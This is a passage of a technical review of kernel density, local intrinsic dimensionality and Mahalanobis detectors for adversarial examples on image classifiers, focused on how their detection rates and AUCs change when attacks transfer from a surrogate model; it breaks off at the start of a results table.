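# Kernel density, local intrinsic dimensionality and Mahalanobis detectors under transferred adversarial attacks

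## What is a transferred attack, and how is its detection measured?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. One defence leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a detector, a second program that scores every input and flags the suspicious ones. The detectors in this report compute their scores from the classifier's internal numbers. Kernel density detectors measure how densely clean examples cluster around an input. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detectors estimate how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from the input. Mahalanobis detectors measure the input's distance from a class average, scaling each direction by how much clean data vary along it.

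In a transferred attack, an attacker without access to the target model, the classifier that the detector protects, attacks another classifier, the surrogate model, and sends the result to the target in the hope that it fools both. Researchers have usually trained and tested these detectors on attacks made directly against the target model, and several studies report that detectors do worse against transferred attacks.

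The classifiers in these studies are neural networks, which are chains of layers. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, write the output of layer i as Fⁱ(x) = ReLU(Aⁱ·Fⁱ⁻¹(x) + bⁱ). The layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights A, adds a constant b to each result, and replaces negative values with zero (ReLU). The last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, and the class with the largest number is the label. The layers between the input and the logits are hidden layers. The numbers a hidden layer outputs for an input, one per unit, are that input's features. Two networks trained on the same images from different random starting weights can produce nearly all the same labels but quite different features.

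Three image datasets recur: MNIST, with 70,000 small greyscale digits; CIFAR-10, with 60,000 small colour pictures of ten kinds of object; and ImageNet, with larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found adversarial examples for every deep network they studied and ran the first cross-model test. They made adversarial examples on each of six MNIST classifiers and tested them on the other five. The attacked classifier mislabelled all of them, by construction, while the others mislabelled from 2% to 87.1%. The rate for a pair of models also depended on which one was attacked. Examples made on one linear classifier fooled a network with two hidden layers 2% of the time, while examples made on that network fooled the linear classifier 28.9% of the time.

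### The attacks

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM computes whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the classifier's loss J, which measures how wrong the output is. It then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss: x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), where y is the correct label. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which some papers call iterative FGSM. BIM repeats the FGSM update with smaller steps and keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update as BIM, and *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) gives a single formula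 for both.

Those attacks have a fixed budget ε, whereas DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the smallest change that flips the label. It treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest decision boundary (the surface where the label changes), and repeats until the label flips. It also enlarges the total change by 2% to push the image past the boundary.

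The Carlini–Wagner attack also seeks a small change, but lets the attacker choose how decisively the classifier should err. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimise

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( max over i≠t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ),

where Z are the logits, t is the wrong label that the attacker wants, and c balances a small change against success. The attack confidence κ is the margin. With κ = 0 the search gains nothing by going past the boundary. With κ = 10 it keeps pushing until the wrong label's logit leads the runner-up by 10. The elastic-net attack (EAD), from Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, adds a penalty β‖x′ − x‖₁ on the sum of the absolute pixel changes, which favours altering fewer pixels. Setting β to zero gives back the Carlini–Wagner attack. AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial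 robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, runs two versions of PGD that need no tuning and two older attacks, FAB and Square Attack, and takes the worst case over all four.

Raising an attack's confidence, κ, can make it much more likely to transfer. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and found that the share of attacks that transferred rose linearly from κ = 0 and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20. *TREND* (2020) offers a plausible reason, which is that DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner at κ = 0 find low-confidence examples fitted to one network, so they fail on a network with a slightly different decision boundary. On ImageNet classifiers, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports that raising κ improved transfer only slightly, and that it remained worse than for EAD or iterative FGSM.

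The same κ can also mean different attack strengths on different networks. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) points out that scaling up a network's parameters scales κ as well. If one network's logits are always twice another's, the two assign the same labels, but κ = 20 on the first is equivalent to κ = 10 on the second. Changing the surrogate while keeping κ fixed may therefore unintentionally change the attack's strength.

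### Why attacks transfer

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, tried to measure how much of the space of attacks two networks share. For a given image, they looked for as many mutually perpendicular directions as possible in which a change of limited size would fool the classifier. Suppose the loss is roughly linear near the image, and a step along the gradient needs only a fraction α of the size limit to cross the decision boundary. Then full-size steps can cross it in up to about 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions. If the limit is five times the step needed, that is about 25 directions.

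On two fully connected MNIST networks (networks in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer), the method found an average of 44.28 such directions on the surrogate, of which 24.87 also fooled the target. This is the source of the often-repeated estimate that the shared space has about 25 dimensions, out of the 784 in an MNIST image. Random mixtures of the directions also fooled the surrogate in 99% of cases and the target in 89%.

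The figure is specific to that pair of networks. Tramèr and colleagues repeated the experiment with two convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image and are the usual choice for photographs. They found 15.18 directions on the surrogate, of which 2.24 transferred.

Their second measurement explains the overlap. Along the adversarial direction, the surrogate's decision boundary was an average distance of 1.64 from the image, and the two networks' boundaries were 0.32 apart. An attack with a budget of 5 goes past both. Two classifiers' boundaries need not be this close, however. Tramèr and colleagues built a counter-example by altering two central pixels in images of 3s and 7s so that the product of their values revealed the digit. A quadratic classifier could use this product, but a linear one could not. Both were still easy to attack, but neither one's adversarial examples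 fooled the other.

Work since 2025 also suggests that the similarity between the two networks determines how well an attack transfers. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), the transfer rate between networks trained from different random seeds fell from 98% to 33% to 5% as the geometry of their features became less similar. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) compared many ImageNet-style convolutional networks and predicted transfer with over 90% accuracy for some attacks, though the results varied between subsets of the data. The kind of similarity that matters may depend on the attack. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), shared pretraining and training data mattered more for a Carlini–Wagner variant, while a shared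 architecture mattered more for the other attack tested.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers networks that compute the same function through different internal representations. A change to the raw image transfers between them, but a change applied directly to the internal representation typically does not. This matters for detectors that use features, because two networks can make the same mistake on the same image while having very different features.

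Many transferred attacks fail. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used BIM to attack ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on 1,000 ImageNet-type images. ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.6% of the attacked images. VGG-16, an older convolutional network, mislabelled 36.5%, and ViT, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, mislabelled 7.5%. Attacks designed for transfer do much better. GRA, among the best-transferring of the gradient-based methods listed alongside BIM, reached 84.6% on VGG-16 and 46.3% on ViT. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels, also affects transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that plain PGD transfers weakly between ordinary networks and noticeably better among adversarially trained ones.

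### Which network is which

A detection test can involve up to three different networks: the target model, the network on which the researchers made the training attacks (the adversarial examples from which the detector learns its decision rule), and the network that the attacker used. In the table, A is always the target model, and the detector always uses A's features. B and C are other classifiers.

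| Setting | Source of training attacks | Source of test attacks | Attack method in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-model attack, familiar method | A | A | same as in training |
| Same-model attack, new method | A | A | different |
| Transferred attack, familiar method | A | B | same as in training |
| Transferred attack, new method | A | B | different |
| Detector trained on transferred attacks, familiar surrogate | B | B | same or different |
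| Detector trained on transferred attacks, new surrogate | B | C | same or different |

If a detector is trained on FGSM attacks generated on A and tested on PGD attacks generated on B, both the attack method and the source network change, so a drop in its score could come from either or both. To isolate the effect of the source network, a study has to keep the attack method fixed and change only the source from A to B. Even then, the change of source also lowers the share of attacks that fool A. Some detectors learn only from clean data, so for them the only question is whether attacks generated on B score differently from those generated on A.

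In all of these settings, the attacker ignores the detector. Carlini and Wagner call this a zero-knowledge adversary when the attack is on the target itself. Their 2017 paper also uses transfer in a harder test, where the attacker knows what kind of detector is used, trains their own copy of the defence, finds inputs that evade the copy, and sends them to the original. A detector that catches ordinary transferred attacks may well fail this test.

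In a transferred attack, the classifier, its features and the detector all stay the same, and only the origin of the malicious input is new. Papers sometimes also use "transfer" for moving a detector to a new classifier, which is a separate problem because every feature the detector reads changes. For example, a rule fitted to scores from 30 layers can't be applied directly to a network with 50.

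### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUC

A detector flags an input when the input's score exceeds a threshold. The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples flagged at that threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs flagged. For example, suppose five clean inputs have scores of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and five adversarial examples have scores of 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. With a threshold of 5.5, the detector flags four adversarial examples and one clean input, so its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 8.5 removes the false alarm but lowers the detection rate to 40%.

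AUC (the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate) doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the chance that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random clean input, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect separation. In the example, the adversarial input scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs of one adversarial and one clean input, so the AUC is 84%.

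The two kinds of measure can give very different results for transferred attacks. Suppose that five transferred attacks all score between 5.1 and 5.4. Each scores higher than four of the five clean inputs, so the AUC is 80%, hardly lower than before. But the detector catches none of them at the old threshold of 5.5, so an operator who set that threshold before the attack would see a detection rate of 0%. The false-alarm rate stays at 20% because the clean inputs have not changed.

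A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. When Carlini and Wagner tested two detectors that train a neural network to recognise attacks, a 70% detection rate on CIFAR-10 came with a 40% false-alarm rate. If 100 of 10,000 inputs were attacks, such a detector would catch 70 of them and also flag 3,960 clean inputs. Some studies use a batch test instead of judging single inputs. This checks whether a set of inputs differs statistically from clean data, so its results are not comparable with either rate.

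### Which attacks count

Every transfer study has to decide whether the detector should flag an attack that fails to fool the target. An adversarial example is usually defined as an input that is close to a natural one and changes the label a given network assigns. This definition is of little help, because an image can meet it for the surrogate but not for the target. Usage was loose from early on. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that an MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of their "adversarial examples", so they also applied the term to the roughly 10% that did not fool the network.

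The better denominator for measuring how well detection carries over is the number of successful attacks, those that the target mislabels, because only these do harm if the detector lets them through. When an attack fails, the target has labelled the image correctly, and a detector that rejects it throws away a right answer. The features of such an image may also be close to those of clean data, which would make it reasonable for the detector to accept it. The argument for counting failures as well is that a failed attempt still shows that someone is attacking, and the same person may try again with a better surrogate.

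The detection rate can depend greatly on whether failed attacks are counted. For example, if 365 of 1,000 transferred attacks succeed, as with BIM from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, a detector might flag 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures. Its detection rate would then be 80% over the successful attacks and about 36% over all 1,000.

When measuring transfer, Tramèr and colleagues kept only images that both networks had labelled correctly before the attack and that fooled the surrogate after it. Without the first condition, the target's ordinary errors would be counted as successful attacks. A detection study that wants only successful attacks must also require that the target mislabels the altered image. The images that pass this filter are not a random sample. When few attacks transfer, they probably include many images that were already close to the target's decision boundary. Different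 surrogates will also leave different sets of images, so a gap between their detection rates may partly reflect which images remained.

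## How do the three detectors score an input?

All three detectors start by running the input through the target model, recording its features at one or more layers, and comparing them with the features of clean images. The score doesn't depend on where the input came from, so a same-model attack and a transferred attack that produced identical features would get identical scores. If detection gets worse after transfer, the cause must be either the features that transferred attacks produce in the target model or the way the detector was trained to classify inputs from their scores.

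### Kernel density

*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) assumes that clean images fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values, a thin curved sheet called a manifold, and that each class has its own portion of the sheet. An adversarial change does not alter what the picture shows, so it should push the image off the sheet rather than along it. If the target model classifies an attacked image of a cat as a dog, the image's features should still lie some distance from those of real dogs.

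The detector takes the label that the target gives the input x, finds the n clean training images with that label, and computes

K(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² ),

where φ stands for the features at the last hidden layer and ‖ ‖ for ordinary straight-line distance. A training image whose features almost coincide with the input's contributes nearly 1 to the sum, and a distant one contributes nearly 0. The function exp(−d²/σ²) is a Gaussian kernel, and its bandwidth σ sets how fast the contribution shrinks with distance. A low density is suspicious. Feinman and colleagues used the last hidden layer because deeper layers tend to flatten out the sheet, which makes straight-line distances more meaningful.

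Suppose the class has only three training images and the bandwidth σ is 1. A clean input at distances 1, 1 and 2 from them has a density of (0.368 + 0.368 + 0.018)/3 = 0.251. An adversarial input at distances 2, 2 and 3 has a density of 0.012, about a twentieth as much, although none of its distances is more than twice as large. This contrast depends heavily on the bandwidth. With σ = 3, the same inputs would score 0.81 and 0.55. With a very small σ, even a clean input that falls between training images would score close to zero. Feinman and colleagues advised choosing the bandwidth that makes the training data most probable, which requires no adversarial examples.

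They also saw a gap in the method. If an attack carries the image very close to real examples of the wrong class, its density will look normal. They therefore paired density with a second score, based on dropout. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units, usually only during training. The detector leaves it on, runs the same input T = 50 times, and measures how much the outputs ŷ vary:

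U(x) = (1/T) · Σ ŷᵀŷ − ȳᵀȳ,

where ȳ is the average output over the runs. If the label depends on which units happen to be active, U is large, and this is common near a decision boundary. An attack could still escape both scores by landing close to real examples of the wrong class and far from any boundary.

Feinman and colleagues tested the pair on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits. They attacked only images that the target had labelled correctly. They used FGSM and two versions of BIM, one that stops as soon as the label changes and one that continues for a fixed number of steps. They also used JSMA, which alters the most influential pixels two at a time, and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that changes as few pixels as possible. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack lowered an image's density in 92.4% of cases, compared with 70.1% for FGSM.

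The long version of BIM shows why combining dropout uncertainty with density can help. It pushed CIFAR-10 images so far past the boundary that uncertainty rose in only 4.0% of cases, while density fell in 98.8%. The combined scores gave an overall AUC of 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN. The lowest AUC for any attack was 72.2%, for FGSM on CIFAR-10. Half of the harmless inputs in these tests carried random noise as large as the adversarial changes, so the detector could not succeed by flagging every disturbed image.

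Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner ran the density test with their own attack and found the opposite on CIFAR-10. They compared each test image with the closest adversarial example they could find for it, and the adversarial image had the higher density 80% of the time. They concluded that the method cannot work on CIFAR-10. It did detect their attack on MNIST. They suggested that this was because the detector is in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's features, and such classifiers were already known to resist attacks on MNIST. The dropout score worked much better, flagging 75% of their attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

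The 80% figure can't be converted directly into an AUC, because it compares each attacked image with its own original, which a working detector never sees. But it contradicts the assumption behind the score, and it is hard to reconcile with the 92.4% that Feinman and colleagues measured. The two experiments differed in at least two ways. Carlini and Wagner used the version of their attack that minimises squared distance, and they attacked a ResNet, whereas Feinman and colleagues used a plain 12-layer convolutional network. The changes to the images also differed greatly in size, averaging 2.70 in straight-line distance for Feinman and colleagues, while Carlini and Wagner reported 0.169 for their attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. An image that has moved so little may not have left the sheet by much.

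### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Kernel density depends on an input's distances to its neighbours. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed a score that depends only on the relative sizes of these distances.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures dimension by how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points are spread evenly, doubling the radius around one of them multiplies the number of neighbours by four on a flat surface, by eight in a solid, and by 2ᵐ in m dimensions. The counts N₁ and N₂ within radii r₁ and r₂ therefore give the dimension as m = ln(N₂/N₁) / ln(r₂/r₁). LID applies this rule very close to a single point. If F(r) is the probability that another data point lies within distance r of that point, LID is the limit of r·F′(r)/F(r) as r approaches zero, which need not be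 a whole number.

Nobody knows F exactly, so the detector estimates the LID from the distances r₁ to r_k between the input and its k nearest clean neighbours:

LID(x) = −1 / [ (1/k) · Σᵢ ln( rᵢ / r_k ) ].

With four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms of the ratios are −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0. Their average is −0.592, which gives an LID of about 1.7. With neighbours at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the average is −0.118 and the LID is about 8.5. In the second case, the number of neighbours rises from zero to four between distances 3 and 4. Such a steep rise is typical of a space with many dimensions, where most of a ball's volume lies near its surface.

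Multiplying all the distances by ten leaves the LID unchanged, but at a bandwidth of 1 it reduces the kernel density of the input with neighbours at 1, 2, 3 and 4 from 0.097 to practically zero. Two points can also have the same kernel density but different LIDs. Ma and colleagues constructed a two-dimensional example where a normal point and an adversarial point had the same kernel density, the same number of neighbours and the same average distance to them, but their estimated LIDs were 1.53 and 4.36.

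Ma and colleagues expected attacks to raise the LID for two reasons. A clean image can vary in only a limited number of ways and still be a natural image, so its neighbours spread out in few dimensions. An attack may alter every pixel independently, which can move the image into a region where neighbours spread out in many more dimensions. The attacked image is also likely to have neighbours from several classes, which together span more dimensions than the examples of any one class.

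Searching all the training images for nearest neighbours would be slow, so the detector searches a random minibatch of 100 clean images. The number of neighbours, k, was 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 30 for SVHN. Ma and colleagues acknowledged that the estimator is unstable with such small samples, but argued that the classifier trained on the scores compensates for this. Minibatches of 1,000 images improved detection further.

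An LID estimate based on 20 neighbours from a random sample of 100 images is not very local. With ten classes, the sample contains about ten images from each, so the 20 nearest neighbours of even an ordinary image must include other classes. In a deep layer, where the classes form separate clusters, an ordinary image would have about ten close neighbours and ten distant ones, and such unequal distances give a low LID. An image between clusters would be at a similar distance from all its neighbours, which gives a high LID. The score may therefore partly measure how firmly an input sits inside one cluster, rather than the dimension of the data around it.

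The experiments fit this interpretation. The detector computes one score for each layer, counting pooling, dropout and similar operations as layers, so the 12-layer network for CIFAR-10 had 26. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, the scores distinguished attacks from other inputs only in the dense layers near the end, and did so best at the softmax output, where the classes are furthest apart.

Ma and colleagues discarded the test images that the target mislabelled, then used 80% of the rest to train the detector and 20% to test it. They trained a separate detector for each attack and tested it on that same attack. As in the kernel density study, the harmless inputs included noisy images. The table gives the AUC in per cent for kernel density alone and for LID.

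| Attack | MNIST: density | MNIST: LID | CIFAR-10: density | CIFAR-10: LID | SVHN: density | SVHN: LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78.1 | 96.9 | 64.9 | 82.4 | 70.4 | 97.6 |
| BIM, stopping at the boundary | 98.1 | 99.6 | 68.4 | 82.5 | 77.2 | 87.6 |
| BIM, fixed number of steps | 98.6 | 99.8 | 98.7 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| JSMA | 68.8 | 92.2 | 85.8 | 95.9 | 86.5 | 95.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 95.2 | 99.2 | 91.4 | 98.9 | 87.4 | 97.6 |

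LID scored higher than kernel density in all fifteen comparisons, whether density was used alone or combined with dropout uncertainty. But Ma and colleagues ran the attacks at their default settings and left the effect of attack confidence to future work. This matters for transfer because attacks with a higher confidence parameter κ tend to transfer better.

In these tests, the researchers took each attacked image's neighbours from the same clean minibatch they had used to make the attacks, so the minibatch included the original image. In actual use, the detector would not have the original and would take the neighbours from the training images.

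### Mahalanobis distance

Kernel density and LID both rely on straight-line distance, which treats every direction in feature space alike. Mahalanobis distance accounts for how clean images vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. Lee and colleagues (2018) built a detector on Mahalanobis distance in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*.

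From the clean training images, the detector computes the average feature vector μ_c of each class c. It then subtracts from each image the average of its own class, pools what remains over all classes, and computes one covariance matrix S. This matrix records how much each feature varies around the class average and how the features vary together. The score of an input is its squared distance to the nearest class average:

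M(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

where f(x) are the input's features. Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front and call the result a confidence score, but the ranking of the inputs is the same. If the features vary independently, the formula reduces to dividing each squared difference by that feature's variance and adding up the results.

Suppose two classes have averages at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and within each class the first feature has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.01. A clean input at (4.5, 0.05) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 0.5²/1 + 0.05²/0.01 = 0.5 from the nearer average. A same-model attack at (3, 0.5) has a squared distance of 1²/1 + 0.5²/0.01 = 26. In straight-line distance, the attack is only about twice as far from the average as the clean input, 1.12 against 0.50. The second feature, which does not distinguish the classes, contributes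 25 of the attack's 26. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) traced much of the method's success to such low-variance directions.

The formula assumes that each class's features form a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape and orientation. Lee and colleagues justified this by noting that a classifier built on these assumptions has the same mathematical form as a softmax classifier, so the features of a trained softmax network might fit these assumptions. They also found that assigning each image to the nearest class average was about as accurate as using the network's own output.

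Although Gaussian clouds of equal shape lead to a softmax classifier, a softmax classifier can also work well without them. Kamoi and Kobayashi called the assumption implausible. The last layer of a softmax network separates classes largely by angle, so the features of each class tend to form a cloud that stretches outward from the origin in its own direction.

Recent work has tried to fix this. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, estimate a separate covariance matrix for each class and reduce the influence of contaminated training examples. One of their estimators searches for the most compact subset of examples, the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and computes the averages and covariances from it. Mahalanobis++, described in *MahaVar* (2026), keeps the shared covariance but first rescales every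 feature vector to the same length, which brings the features closer to the Gaussian assumption. The older detector of Lee and colleagues is still used as a baseline, for example in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), which fits Gaussians to clean training data and uses the distance to the nearest class as the score.

Lee and colleagues added two refinements. Before computing the score, the detector changes the input slightly so as to reduce its distance to the nearest class:

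x̂ = x − ε · sign( ∇ₓ M(x) ).

This is an FGSM step that makes the input look more typical instead of trying to change its label. It is meant to widen the gap between clean and abnormal inputs. The other refinement is to compute a score at the end of each of the network's main blocks and combine the scores. At each of these points, the detector first averages every feature over all positions in the image, which keeps the covariance matrix to a manageable size.

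Lee and colleagues tested each refinement on a related task, detecting SVHN images given to a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the plain score from the last hidden layer flagged 54.5% of the SVHN images. The input change raised this to 92.3%, combining layers raised it to 91.5%, and using both raised it to 96.4%. The test used unfamiliar images rather than attacks, so the results indicate only that the refinements can make a large difference.

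For adversarial examples, Lee and colleagues used both refinements and compared the result with LID and with a kernel density detector that combined density with the network's highest softmax value instead of dropout uncertainty. They ran four attacks against a 34-layer ResNet and a 100-layer DenseNet, a convolutional network in which each layer also receives the outputs of the earlier layers in its block. The datasets were CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. When each detector was trained on the same attack it was tested on, Mahalanobis had a higher AUC than LID in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was DeepFool on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, where Mahalanobis reached 83.4% and LID 85.1%. Across the networks and datasets, the Mahalanobis AUC was at least 99.6% against FGSM and ranged from 87.1% to 97.0% against the Carlini–Wagner attack.

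### From layer scores to a decision

An LID or Mahalanobis detector ends up with a list of scores, one per layer, and needs a rule that turns them into a single number. All three original studies used logistic regression. If the scores are s₁ to s_L, it computes

z = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_L s_L

and converts z into an estimated probability of attack, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The weights w and the constant b come from training on inputs that the researchers have labelled as harmless or adversarial. The procedure looks for the values that make those labels as probable as possible.

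Suppose an LID detector has two layers, with weights of 0.2 for the early layer and 1 for the late layer, and b = −6. A clean input with scores of 5 and 2 gives z = −6 + 1 + 2 = −3, an estimated probability of about 5%. An attack with scores of 5 and 8 gives z = 3, or about 95%. The early layer gives both inputs the same score, so it doesn't help distinguish them. Lee and colleagues relied on training to give such layers weights close to zero.

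A weight can also be negative. If the training attacks lower the score in some layer, the detector treats low scores there as evidence of an attack, regardless of what the theory behind the score predicts. The weights therefore reflect how the training attacks moved the features of this particular target, and may not suit attacks that move those features differently.

The studies differed in where the training examples came from. Feinman and colleagues attacked every correctly labelled training image with each of their attack methods, put the density and uncertainty scores on a common scale, and fitted the regression to these scores. Lee and colleagues trained their detectors on a random 10% of the test images and evaluated them on the rest. Like Ma and colleagues, they fitted the regression to one attack at a time, which makes the test easier for the detector than a mixture of attacks would.

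Attacks influence more than the weights. The table separates what each detector takes from clean data from what it takes from training attacks.

| Detector | From clean data | From training attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | stored features of each class; the bandwidth, when it maximises the probability of the training data | weights for combining density with uncertainty; the bandwidth, when it maximises detection |
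| LID | the minibatch of reference images | weight of each layer; the number of neighbours k |
| Mahalanobis | class averages and shared covariance | weight of each layer; the size ε of the input change |

Bandwidth appears in both columns because researchers set it in different ways. When Ma and colleagues tested kernel density, they searched for the bandwidth with the highest AUC averaged over all attacks instead of following the original advice. The search gave 3.79 for MNIST, 1.0 for SVHN and 0.26 for CIFAR-10. The number of neighbours for LID came from a similar search, but LID's AUC varied less with the setting.

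A detector can use any single-layer score without training on attacks, because a sample of clean inputs is enough to set a threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate. Feinman and colleagues tested density alone in this way. If attacks are used for training, logistic regression on one score can reverse the ranking of the inputs, by giving the score a negative weight, but cannot otherwise change it. With 26 scores, many rankings are possible, and the training attacks determine which one the detector uses. A kernel density detector that uses density alone therefore depends much less on its training attacks than a full LID or Mahalanobis detector does.

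### Same-model results compared

Even without transfer, results for the same detector vary widely between studies. The next table shows the AUC in per cent for Carlini–Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10. In every case, the researchers generated both the training and test attacks on the target model.

| Study | Target model | Density with uncertainty | LID | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | 12-layer convolutional network | 92.2 | – | – |
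| Ma and colleagues | 12-layer convolutional network | 93.8 | 98.9 | – |
| Lee and colleagues | DenseNet | 58.7 | 80.1 | 87.3 |
| Lee and colleagues | ResNet | 55.9 | 82.2 | 95.8 |

Lee and colleagues found that density with uncertainty performed close to chance, although they used Ma and colleagues' code for both kernel density and LID. The different uncertainty score may explain part of the gap, but not why LID also fell by 17 to 19 points. The architecture is a plausible cause, because kernel density did well on the plain 12-layer networks and badly on the ResNet and the DenseNet. Carlini and Wagner found the higher densities on a ResNet too. However, none of these studies changed the architecture while keeping the attack and its settings fixed, so this explanation remains a guess. A low AUC on transferred attacks is therefore hard to interpret without a same-model result for the same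 target, detector and attack settings.

Attack success rates also varied. The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled Lee and colleagues' networks almost every time, but after FGSM the ResNet still labelled 24% of CIFAR-10 images and 49% of SVHN images correctly. The Mahalanobis detector's AUC for FGSM on the SVHN ResNet was 99.6%. If the test included the failed attacks, the detector must have flagged most of them too, which would mean it was responding to the altered pixels and not only to the wrong label.

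AUC also overstates how useful the detectors would be in practice. In their 2021 review, Li and colleagues retested kernel density and LID, counted only successful attacks, and reported detection rates at three false-alarm rates. These are their CIFAR-10 results, in per cent.

| Attack | Detector | AUC | Detected at 1% false alarms | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | Kernel density | 94.5 | 6.8 | 46.4 | 91.1 |
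| Carlini–Wagner | LID | 94.7 | 22.0 | 66.8 | 85.6 |
| FGSM | Kernel density | 87.3 | 13.6 | 40.1 | 57.2 |
| FGSM | LID | 95.7 | 38.5 | 75.3 | 87.5 |
| PGD | Kernel density | 79.1 | 1.8 | 14.8 | 28.5 |
| PGD | LID | 77.7 | 9.3 | 31.7 | 44.8 |

Kernel density and LID have almost the same AUC against the Carlini–Wagner attack. But when only 1% of clean inputs may trigger an alarm, kernel density catches 7% of attacks and LID catches three times as many. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, kernel density catches slightly more than LID. A service that receives few attacks among many ordinary inputs needs a low false-alarm rate. At such rates, both detectors were already weak in 2021 against attacks made directly on the target.

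The review also confirms that the baselines' results vary widely between studies. For Carlini–Wagner attacks on MNIST, Li and colleagues measured an AUC of 78.5% for LID, whereas Ma and colleagues had reported 99.2%. Kernel density reached 93.2% in the review, which reversed the ranking of the two detectors on that dataset.

More recently, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, applied all three scores to a different kind of target, CLIP, which labels an image by comparing it with short text descriptions. They averaged the AUC over PGD, Carlini–Wagner and an attack that warps the image. On CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis distance reached 69.3%, kernel density 68.9% and LID 65.6%. On STL-10, another dataset of photographs in ten classes, the figures were 73.2%, 75.2% and 64.8%, in the same order.

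The attacks in that comparison were harder to detect than ordinary same-model attacks because each one also tried to evade the detector in question. Against PGD on CIFAR-10, the new detector that Vashagh and Razavi-Far propose had an AUC of 98.9% when the attack ignored the detector and 82.4% when the attack took it into account. Carlini and Wagner evaded kernel density in a similar way in 2017 by adding a penalty for low density to their attack. On MNIST, this raised the average change to the image from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice it.

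## What happens when only the attack method changes?

A detector can perform worse on an attack method it wasn't trained on, even when the attacker still works directly on the target model. To measure this, researchers keep the target model, its features and the detector fixed, train the detector on one attack, and test it on others. The training attack is nearly always FGSM, because it uses a single gradient step and so takes little compute.

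A low score in such a test has two possible causes. The new attack may be hard to detect whatever the detector was trained on, or the rule learned from FGSM may not suit it. To separate them, a study also needs the AUC of a detector trained on the new attack. Suppose a detector trained on FGSM has an AUC of 98% on FGSM and 70% on a new attack, and training on the new attack would raise the second figure only to 72%. Of the 28-point drop, training on FGSM instead of the new attack then accounts for 2 points, and the new attack's difficulty accounts for the other 26.

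### Early results

Ma and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10 with their 12-layer convolutional network. Each cell of the table gives two AUCs in per cent, the first with the detector trained on that row's attack and the second with it trained on FGSM.

| Attack in the test | Kernel density | Dropout uncertainty | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
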